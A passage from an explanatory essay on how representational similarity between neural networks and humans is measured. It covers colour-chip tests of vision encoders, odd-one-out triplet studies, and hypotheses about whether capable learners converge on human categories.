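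Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit a second set as closely as possible. The score is the share of the second set's variance that the fit explains. For the three greys, this is also 0.75. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used the method to compare 77 open models with people on 128 objects in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. Scores from centred kernel alignment and from correlating dissimilarity matrices agreed closely with the Procrustes scores.

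Measures of overall geometry can therefore rank models in much the same way. However, these models ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, and some had not been trained to follow instructions. Differences that large are likely to appear on any reasonable measure.

A high score also does not show which features two systems share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of agreement. In one, the representations of one system can be translated into those of the other. In the other, individual features match one to one. In the paper's experiments, training for either kind did not reliably produce the other.

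### Eleven vision encoders and the colour chips

Colour is a clear case in which different measures give different results. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested eleven vision encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding, on the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey. Some encoders had learned from captions and others from object labels. The DINOv2 encoders had learned from images alone, and the masked autoencoders by filling in hidden parts of images.

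The human standard was COLIBRI, a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. It has 86 categories, and a colour can belong to several of them to different degrees. A colour's membership in a category is the product of how well it fits the category's hue, saturation and intensity, so fits of 0.6, 1 and 0.5 give a membership of 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. For the cluster scores, Igali and Shamoi assigned each chip to the category in which it had the highest membership. For the graded scores, they compared the encoder's dissimilarities with dissimilarities between the full lists of 86 memberships.

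COLIBRI's categories partly follow perceived distance, so an encoder could match them just by reproducing CIELAB. The researchers removed this contribution with a partial correlation. Let r_mh be the correlation between the model and the human standard, r_mc between the model and CIELAB distance, and r_hc between the human standard and CIELAB distance. The partial correlation is

(r_mh − r_mc × r_hc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_hc²)).

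For example, suppose r_mh is 0.6 and r_hc is 0.8. If the model's correlation with CIELAB distance is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.09, and nearly all of the model's agreement with people could come from that distance. If the model's correlation with CIELAB distance is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.51, and the distance could explain much less of the same raw agreement.

The table shows five of the eleven encoders, tested with the chips drawn as shaded spheres. The silhouette score is higher when chips lie closer to their own category than to the nearest other category.

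| Encoder | Learned from | Adjusted Rand index | Silhouette | Graded alignment | Same, controlling for CIELAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Hidden image parts | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Images alone | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | Captions | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP-L | Captions | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Captions | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

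The adjusted Rand index barely separates the eleven encoders, which all scored between 0.27 and 0.36 with overlapping margins of error. Graded alignment after controlling for CIELAB ranged from 0.47 to about zero, with the two masked autoencoders clearly ahead of the others. Comparing only the clusters would therefore miss large differences in how the encoders organise colour. On the silhouette score, MAE-large was near the bottom.

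Igali and Shamoi suggest that training an encoder to reconstruct pixels makes it more likely to keep precise colour information. They do not treat this as established, because the encoders also differ in size and training data. The human standard, COLIBRI, may also have favoured the masked autoencoders, because it calculates memberships from hue, saturation and intensity, which are a simple conversion of red, green and blue pixel values. Controlling for CIELAB does not remove the effect of distances between pixel values, so part of the masked autoencoders' lead could come from preserving those values rather than from human-like categories.

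Other studies rank the same kinds of network differently. CLIP did best in Akbarinia's odd-one-out test with colour names. Igali and Shamoi cite a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements of colour similarity. The rankings are compatible because a network can name colours correctly without matching the degree to which each colour belongs to its category.

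### Comparing choices

In an odd-one-out triplet, a person or model sees three items and picks the one least similar to the other two. Companies often keep the embeddings of their strongest models private, but this task only requires a model to answer questions. It also avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways, and the third item gives each comparison a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third item is a table but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

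A softmax rule turns similarities into choices. If S_bc is the similarity of b and c, the probability of picking a as the odd one out is

P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)].

The temperature T controls how random the choices are. If tomato and milk have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 with the table, the table is the odd one out with probability 0.79 at T = 1, 0.58 at T = 2 and 0.96 at T = 0.5. If wine replaces the table, with a similarity of 4 to milk and 2 to the tomato, the tomato becomes the most likely odd one out, with probability 0.67 at T = 1, although its similarity to milk has not changed. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* leaves out the randomness and always keeps the most similar pair together, which let the researchers simulate 20 million choices by an image network.

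The largest collection of human triplet judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. These kinds form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes 4.70 million judgements, which cover less than half a percent of those triplets.

People often disagree about a triplet, so even a perfect model could not predict every answer. The highest accuracy a model could achieve is called the noise ceiling. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) estimated it from 1,000 triplets that 30 people had each judged. Predicting each person's answer from the most common answer among the other 29 was right 67.8% of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2022) cites a ceiling of 67.2%. The ceiling is an average across triplets.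 For example, it would be 67.5% if people agreed 95% of the time on half of the triplets and 40% of the time on the rest. A model with 60% accuracy is therefore much closer to the ceiling than to the 33% expected from guessing.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two older models. ChatGPT-3.5 received a description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. From each model's choices, they estimated 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", and gave every object a weight on each. Two objects count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. The same method had produced 66 dimensions from the human choices.

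These dimensions predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's own remaining choices and 63.4% of Gemini's, which shows how well they summarise each model. To measure how well the models match people, Du and colleagues instead correlated the models' dimensions with the human ones. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. The researchers also count 38 dimensions as common to people and both models, but the threshold for this count is a correlation of only 0.2, at which one dimension accounts for 4% of the variance in the other.

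The models again matched people better on broad categories than on details. When Du and colleagues used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 broad categories, they sorted 87% correctly with the human dimensions, 83% with ChatGPT-3.5's and 78% with Gemini's. But neither model had the dimensions for white, red and black that people had. The models instead divided food more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables and for frozen treats. The lack of colour dimensions is understandable for ChatGPT-3.5, which was given definitions of the kinds of object rather than descriptions of the photographs. Gemini's input included the colours, but it still gave them little weight. A model that can name colours can therefore still use colour less than people do when judging which objects are alike.

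The score also depends on how researchers test the model. When Du and colleagues compared the vision-language model Qwen2-VL with people, similarities based on its odd-one-out choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while similarities based on its embeddings had a correlation of only 0.42. This is another reason to be cautious about Shani and colleagues' typicality result, which comes from embeddings. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested the older GPT-3 and found that the similarities implied by its triplet choices accounted for 80% of the variance in those implied by people's choices, but less than half of the variance in those implied by GPT-3's own lists of object features.

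Ogg and colleagues asked newer models to rate how related pairs of words were, using 67 words that eight people had already rated. GPT-5-mini's average ratings correlated with the people's average at 0.776, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.765. Correlations between two individual people ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, with a median of 0.50. Averaging removes individual noise, so the models' higher correlations do not show that they match human judgments better than a person does.

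A rough calculation gives a fairer standard. If each person's ratings combined a shared pattern with an equal amount of personal noise, any two people's ratings would have a correlation of 0.50. A typical person's ratings would then have a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the other seven, and a perfect model of the shared pattern would have a correlation of 0.94 with the average of all eight. GPT-5-mini's correlation is between these two values, so it predicts the group better than a typical member would but misses some of what the members have in common.

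GPT-5-mini agreed with people less about pairs from different categories (correlation 0.63) than about pairs within a category, such as cow and goat (0.86). People rated "eye", "ear" and "finger" as related to most animals, while the models mostly did not. The models' ratings also varied much less between runs than people's ratings varied between individuals, so the models captured the average rating far better than the disagreement among people. There were only eight raters, so these details need checking on a larger group.

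### Flexible fitting

Many studies adjust a network's representation before comparing it with people. They usually multiply the embeddings by a matrix of weights fitted to human judgements, which can strengthen, weaken or mix features. This is useful because a network may contain all the right information but emphasise the wrong parts of it. However, the fitting may also remove the differences the comparison was meant to reveal.

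Suppose one network gives shape ten times the weight of colour, and another gives colour ten times the weight of shape. Without adjustment, they make opposite choices whenever the two features conflict. If a researcher can rescale each network's features to fit human data, both end up with the same weights and predict people's choices equally well, so the scores no longer show which network was closer to people at the start.

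Avitan and Golan tested how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They fitted 20 vision networks to the human judgements about THINGS, then used one network at a time to generate artificial answers with as much randomness as human ones. Next, they fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch and checked whether the network that had generated them predicted new answers best. With 4.2 million training triplets, it did so in fewer than 80% of the simulations. With 100,000 triplets, which is still a large experiment, it did so in fewer than half. Random guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time.

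One version of CLIP was repeatedly and wrongly ranked first on answers that other networks had generated. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so differences in the number of adjustable weights were not the main cause. Networks were harder to identify when the fitting had changed their representations a lot. In a larger set of 30 networks, even the type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) was identified correctly in only 74% of the simulations.

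Without fitting, networks are easier to tell apart but predict people less well, which Avitan and Golan describe as a trade-off between accuracy and identifiability. Their percentages apply only to the networks and task they tested. Comparisons with real people are harder still, because none of the candidate networks is an exact model of the human mind.

For questions about inductive bias, the unadjusted comparison is usually more relevant. A fitted comparison tests whether researchers can use human data to extract human judgements from a network. An unadjusted one comes closer to testing whether the network groups things as humans do without that fitting, although the result still depends on which layer and similarity formula the researcher chooses. Fitting is less of a problem when the target is not human data. For example, De Vries and colleagues trained new final layers on arbitrary bands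 of hue, so the human-like colour borders they found could not have come from human colour names in that last step.

### Context

Measures that give each pair of items one fixed similarity assume that similarity does not depend on context. The softmax rule allows a third item to change the choice, as in the tomato example, but not the similarities themselves. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 that people's similarity judgements depend on context and are not even symmetrical. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", had already argued that things can be alike in too many ways for similarity to have a single meaning. The ugly duckling theorem raises the same difficulty, because how similar two things are depends on how much weight each property has.

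In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the weights vary. One example uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The horse and cart could go with the dog, because both pictures contain animals, or with the canoe, because both contain vehicles. When people judged the pictures in the context of a deer, they picked the canoe as the odd one out.

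In a simplified version, each picture has a 1 or a 0 for "animal" and for "vehicle": (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (1, 1) for the horse and cart. If both features have a weight of 1, the horse and cart is equally similar to the other two. If the deer raises the weight of "animal" to 2 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the horse and cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and to the canoe 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the softmax rule then picks the canoe as the odd one out with probability 0.74.

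Born and colleagues learned such weights from human choices and improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored context. This gain shows that fixed similarities miss something systematic in how people choose. Because the extra weights were fitted to human data, the improvement is not evidence that the underlying networks are more human-like than they seemed.

Context also complicates the use of colour as a test case, because plain chips differ only in colour. The missing dimensions that Du and colleagues reported suggest that a model could match people's judgements of the chips perfectly and still give colour too little weight when judging objects that also differ in shape and use.

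### New items

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that agreement on one set of items does not guarantee agreement on others, and the experiments contain examples. When Igali and Shamoi drew the chips as flat patches instead of shaded spheres, OpenCLIP-L's graded alignment after controlling for CIELAB rose from −0.03 to 0.16. In photographs, the encoders trained with captions were best at identifying the main object's colour, while the masked autoencoders were best at identifying the background colour.

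Using many items does not solve the problem if they are all of the same kind. Avitan and Golan tested networks on photographs held out from fitting, but these came from the same collection as the photographs used for fitting. Random triplets also contain few difficult comparisons. If the objects in THINGS fell into 18 equally large categories, only about 3 triplets in 1,000 would have all three items from the same category. A model could do well on the other 997 without predicting how people compare one vegetable with another.

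Avitan and Golan recommend using items unlike those in the training data and choosing triplets on which the candidate models disagree. For colour, an obvious step is to add the dull and pale colours the standard grid mostly omits, because two systems that agree on all 330 chips could still divide those colours differently.

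## Do capable learners arrive at human categories on their own?

Neural networks with different designs and training data often treat the same things as similar, and their similarity judgements partly match people's. There are three hypotheses about why, which are easy to confuse because they all predict that capable networks will resemble one another. But each proposes a different cause, so they have different implications for whether the resemblance would persist if the data, sensors or goals changed.

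### Platonic, natural and convergent

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it are both shadows of the same apple, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on text should become more alike as each learns more about apples. Huh and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks causes this convergence, because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to learn the best representation. The hypothesis is mainly about models, and although Huh and colleagues think brains resemble them because brains face similar problems,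 models could develop similar representations that differ from people's.

The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis says more about the world. Most details of a physical system make no difference to things far away from it. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the machine depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. Let X be the full state of the gear, Y the state of something distant, and f(X) a short summary of X. The summary is a good abstraction if

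P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so that anyone who knows the angle learns nothing more about Y from the positions of the atoms. Wentworth conjectures that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that many kinds of mind will learn them, and that everyday human concepts are largely the same summaries. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but on this view they would quickly form one if it snowed.

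Colour shows that the hypothesis could hold for some categories and fail for others. Whether a tomato is red or green helps to predict its taste and how soon it will rot, but the exact hue at which English speakers switch from "green" to "blue" predicts little besides how they name colours.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the way learners often converge on similar categories to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast. Squid hunt in the same water but look different because their ancestors had no backbone. Learners should likewise form similar categories when they have similar data, sensors, goals and designs, and may diverge when one of these changes. The essay predicts that a few abstractions, such as solid objects and arithmetic, will be very widespread because every learner has limited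 computing power and benefits from compressing its data. On this view, convergence results from pressures that learners share and need not reveal anything about the world.

One reader of the essay objected that natural abstractions would require a single correct way to measure similarity. Colours that are close in red, green and blue values may be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that Wentworth's approach uses probabilities instead of distances. This is correct about the formula, because renaming the states of X one for one leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. But a learner needs an inductive bias to estimate these probabilities from limited data.

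### Do models converge on one another?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training tasks and data. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, and measuring the share of nearest neighbours that the two had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

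Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. A network with far more dimensions than there are test items can give nearly every item a direction of its own. Its table of similarities then records little except that each item resembles itself, and all such tables look alike. If two representations are just independent random numbers, with n items and d dimensions each, their centred kernel alignment is about

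d / (n + d).

With 1,024 items, that is 0.20 for 256 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by breaking the link between pictures and captions. They shuffle the items of one model, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many such shuffles show which scores chance can produce. The threshold τ is the score that unrelated models would exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

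(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose two small models score 0.25 with a threshold of 0.10, while two large models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.28. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.17, so the large models' apparent advantage came from their size.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Centred kernel alignment had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on that measure because two random lists of ten neighbours overlap by only about 1% on average (10/1,023), however wide the models are. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items, and call this the Aristotelian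 representation hypothesis.

A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one. The figure of 0.85 measures how consistently agreement rises as models improve. It doesn't measure the amount of agreement, and it would be just as high if the overlap rose steadily from 5% to 10%.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison varies two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while centred kernel alignment covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. They added a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the items with the smallest total length. In the same kind of comparison, again with 204 pairs, the overlap was above chance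 for every pair and generally grew with model size, even after the correction.

Next, they required the lengths of shared links to match as well. Under the mildest setting, a link whose length differs by 10% between the models counts as 0.91 of a link. Under the two stricter settings, it counts as 0.39 and practically zero. Average tree overlap fell to 83%, 35% and 6% of its original value, and neighbour overlap fell almost identically. Some fall was inevitable because a stricter rule can only lower the score, but the growth in overlap with model size also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

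The spanning tree may be less global than it seems, though. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Suppose a person and a model both find red closest to orange and green closest to blue. The person's tree connects the two pairs through orange and green, and the model's connects them through red and green. The trees share two links out of three, but both shared links join nearest neighbours, and the trees differ on the only link between the pairs. In the vision and language models Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but did not clearly increase with model size.

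Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends on how many dimensions the models effectively use, so the correction can itself create a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the trend in similarity kept its direction after the correction. It is therefore still an open question whether models are converging on overall geometry.

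Measured agreement between models also depends on the size of the test set. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Koepke and colleagues, who found that the overlap in nearest neighbours collapses on larger collections of pictures and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test measures much finer distinctions. With some encoders, overlap stayed almost stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Two models may both place a photograph of a parrot near other birds but differ on which parrot it most resembles. This coarse agreement could be enough for categories such as "bird".

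Even real agreement between models may come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a higher centred kernel alignment with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). It attributes this to the shared transformer architecture, which makes the models similar at the start, before training drives them apart. Untrained networks may also agree because they pass on similarities already present in the input. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text in one direction with one that reads it in both. The three resembled each other more than any of them resembled the fourth, as measured by centred kernel alignment, and architecture predicted similarity better than the source of the data did. However, neighbour overlap did not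 separate the fourth model from the other three, and four models are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Are the shared features human ones?

Models could converge on features that mean nothing to people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs and broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions, giving each photograph a weight on each dimension. They then matched each model's dimensions one to one with every other model's and measured how well the weights agreed. After a correction for chance, a dimension would score 1 if every other model had the same dimension and 0 if its matches were no better than chance.

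The scores for how widely each dimension was shared ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from universal. For 1,059 of the dimensions, volunteers looked at the photographs with the highest weights and judged what they had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. About 80% of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by kind of object or concept, sometimes combined with similar appearance.

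The shared dimensions also predicted human choices better. Mahner and colleagues divided each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half and used each to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The more shared half was right 42% of the time and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Models with more widely shared dimensions also tended to be better at predicting people's choices (a correlation of 0.76) and the activity of cells in a visual area of macaque monkeys' brains (0.74).

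This is the best evidence here that convergence between models is related to human judgements. But people agree with each other about 67% of the time on such triplets, and the more shared half of the dimensions gets only about a quarter of the way from chance to that ceiling. The less shared dimensions also contributed just as much to the models' own similarity judgements.

If capability drives convergence, as the Platonic hypothesis proposes, larger and more accurate models should also have more widely shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how widely a model's dimensions were shared and either its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy at recognising objects (−0.04). They used a different measure from Huh and colleagues, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the link between capability and convergence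 depends on what researchers compare.

They also conclude that no single choice of architecture, training task or data explains which dimensions are shared. But a model trained only on faces had an average score of 0.056, while otherwise identical models trained on varied objects scored slightly above 0.10. Among networks that differed only in their task, object recognition produced the most widely shared dimensions and removing visual noise produced the least widely shared. The average for each kind of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts this dependence on data and goals.

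Nearly all of the 162 models had learned from photographs that people took, and many from labels or captions that people wrote. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours models built for tasks that people find useful, and that the test pictures show everyday objects. They also examined nine models that had been trained further on human similarity judgements, and in eight of them the dimensions had become more widely shared. Human influence can therefore increase the agreement that the study measures.

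### Where learners differ from people

Agreement on everyday objects does not extend reliably to abstract relations. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 networks with macaques, US children, US adults and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group in Bolivia. Each had to choose the option that matched a sample. One task depended on the look and meaning of pictures, another on the regularity of shapes, and the most abstract on relations between things. The more abstract the task, the more the networks' and monkeys' choices differed from those of adults.

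The networks' internal similarities still had structure in common with all the human groups. Li and colleagues suggest that networks which fail to behave like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. Another possibility is that the networks have the relevant information but do not use it to choose. In either case, networks with human-like representations did not always make human-like choices. Architecture, size, training method and language supervision all affected how closely the networks matched people, so human-like abstraction seems to depend on the details of training.

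Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts in a 270-million-parameter model that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They took positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). At each of four layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the concepts from the model's activity. The most successful kind of probe was right about 80% to 85% of the time in the early layers, but typically 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18.

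Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the drop in probe accuracy. Early layers are close to the input, a description of the board that contains everything needed to recognise an outpost. Probes trained on human labels may succeed there only because the model has not yet discarded information about the position. Later layers have to select a move, and they can drop information that no longer matters without replacing human concepts with alien ones. Running the same probes directly on the board description would show how much the early layers add.

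They also tested probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The rules of movement and the strategic concepts remain the same, but memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost 1 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept and method. Control of the centre means the same in both games, yet the best probe's accuracy on it fell from 77% to 73%. The probes therefore detected something partly tied to familiar positions, although the loss was often modest.

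AlphaZero is a better test of independent discovery, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looked for a long list of human chess concepts in the network's layers and traced how the network acquired them during training. If the network has one of these concepts, it cannot have copied it from human players. But people invented chess, and AlphaZero played it with the same rules and goal, so it still shared much of the human environment.

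### Features that people do not use

Small changes to a picture, often too small for people to see, can make a network misclassify it with great confidence. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a famous example in which a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other networks with different architectures and training sets often misclassify the same altered picture, and they may even give it the same wrong label. This counts against what many supposed at first, that each network had memorised accidental noise in its own training data.

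An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested why. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then trained new networks on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". The new networks nevertheless recognised ordinary photographs of cats, so they must have learned from patterns that people did not notice but that help to identify cats. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate.

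The networks label the altered pictures the same way as each other but differently from people, so models can converge without converging on human categories. The features also predict correct labels in ordinary photographs, so using them is not simply a mistake.

Buckner warns against concluding that the features must be real properties of cats. They could be artefacts, which are useful for prediction but arise partly from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare, for example, helps show where the sun is, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. But a feature is not an artefact just because people cannot see it. Some birds have four types of colour receptor and see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans. Buckner proposes checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else in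 the world.

He connects this to Goodman's riddle about "grue". Even if evolution gave people a useful sense of similarity, as Quine argued, a network might start from a different one and also make good predictions.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses adversarial examples to argue that apparent agreement can be fragile. An ordinary classifier and a person agree about photographs of apples, but a slight alteration can make the classifier label one a toaster. Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required consistent answers. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the alteration that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the cloud's white areas as snow. In the essay's terms, the human-like category depends on the classifier's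 design as well as the pictures. The result also slightly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the more robust classifiers moved closer to human categories.

### Why training on human data weakens the evidence

Photographs are a selective sample of the world. People point cameras at things that interest them, usually from human height and with the main object near the middle. Cameras record three colour values because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Text is even more selective, since people write what they think is worth saying, using categories they already have. A network that predicts captions well has to learn those categories, whether or not they match any structure outside human life.

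Bayes' rule shows how much human-made training data can weaken the evidence from a match between a network's categories and human ones. Suppose that the probability of a match is 0.9 if human categories follow structure in the world, and 0.8 if they merely reflect human habits that the network can learn from its training data. A match then multiplies the odds that human categories follow structure in the world by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. For a network trained without human-made data, the second probability might be 0.1, and a match would multiply the odds by 9. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one network trained without human influence could be more informative than hundreds trained with it.

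Like the training, the tests use data that people selected, so a comparison between pictures and captions can detect only the similarities that people's choice of pictures and words preserves. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a measured representation depends on the test data as well as the model, and that researchers disagree about what models are supposed to converge on.

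*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of pictures and text become similar but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that every sensor records different events differently. Human colour vision breaks this assumption, because lights with different spectra can look identical. Huh and colleagues recognise the general problem. Touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, so a learner with only touch could not converge fully with one that sees.

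Agreement between models also does not establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a certain state occurs in a network whenever it is shown a dog, and sometimes when it is shown a horse in poor light, the state might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same pattern of activity in a second network would not show which interpretation is right, because that network would respond to the same horses. Landau and Keren argue that researchers must also examine how the rest of the system uses the state. Without that, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

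### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

The hypotheses make different predictions about learners that have less in common with people and with each other. Some are not stated precisely, so the table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Change | Platonic representation | Natural abstraction | Convergent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on automatic recordings, without human text, labels or choice of scene | Capable models still agree with one another | They also find many human categories, such as water and snow | They find very general ones, such as solid objects, but fewer that depend on human interests |
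| Give models different sensors | Models agree as far as the sensors carry the same information | Categories that both sensors can detect survive | Agreement weakens as the sensors become less alike |
| Alter test items to exploit small differences | No clear prediction | Agreement on natural categories mostly survives | Agreement often breaks down |

No result in the table would be decisive alone. If a model failed to find a human category, a defender of natural abstractions could say that the model needed more data, or that the category was never a natural one. Before running the experiment, researchers would have to list the categories they expect models to find. Success would also be stronger evidence if the models had different architectures, because a shared design could not then explain their agreement.

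Colour offers a fairly easy way to test this. Instruments can record the full spectrum of light from forests, deserts and coasts at places and times chosen at random. Researchers could pass the same recordings through simulated eyes with three human receptors, four bird receptors or a dozen arbitrary ones, and train a network on each to predict something other than colour, such as whether a fruit is ripe or how a scene will change over the next hour. De Vries and colleagues' method of shifting training bands could then locate any colour boundaries without giving the networks colour names. Boundaries that moved with the receptors would depend on the viewer. If some stayed in place for every kind of eye and also matched human ones, that would be evidence that people's colour words follow structure in the landscape.

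## Should a learner be made to share human categories?

Sharing human categories helps a learner when the right answer depends on human judgment, but not necessarily when it depends on facts about nature. The formula for a learner's expected error implies that a bias helps if it favours the labels that are likely in the learner's task. In some cases, that task is to predict which words people will choose.

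Suppose an online shop's software has to decide which scarves to list as green. If 70% of customers call a scarf green and 30% call it blue, "green" is the better listing, whatever a measurement of the dye shows. Software that is already biased towards human colour categories therefore starts with an advantage.

A paint maker may instead want to predict how much near-infrared light a pigment reflects, since this light heats a roof even though people can't see it. Suppose two pigments look black, but one reflects 5% of this light and the other 45%. A learner that groups them as "black" and predicts the average of 25% is wrong by 20 percentage points for each. A learner that groups pigments by their chemistry might do much better. Human categories can still help predict natural outcomes, as when a tomato's redness helps to predict its taste, but they aren't guaranteed to help.

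Some tasks use human judgements as labels even though the goal is to predict a fact. A doctor's label on a scan is a judgement, for example, but the patient needs to know whether the disease is there. A learner trained to match doctors will pick up their categories and their mistakes, while one trained on later biopsy results could find a grouping that doctors do not use.

### Shape and texture

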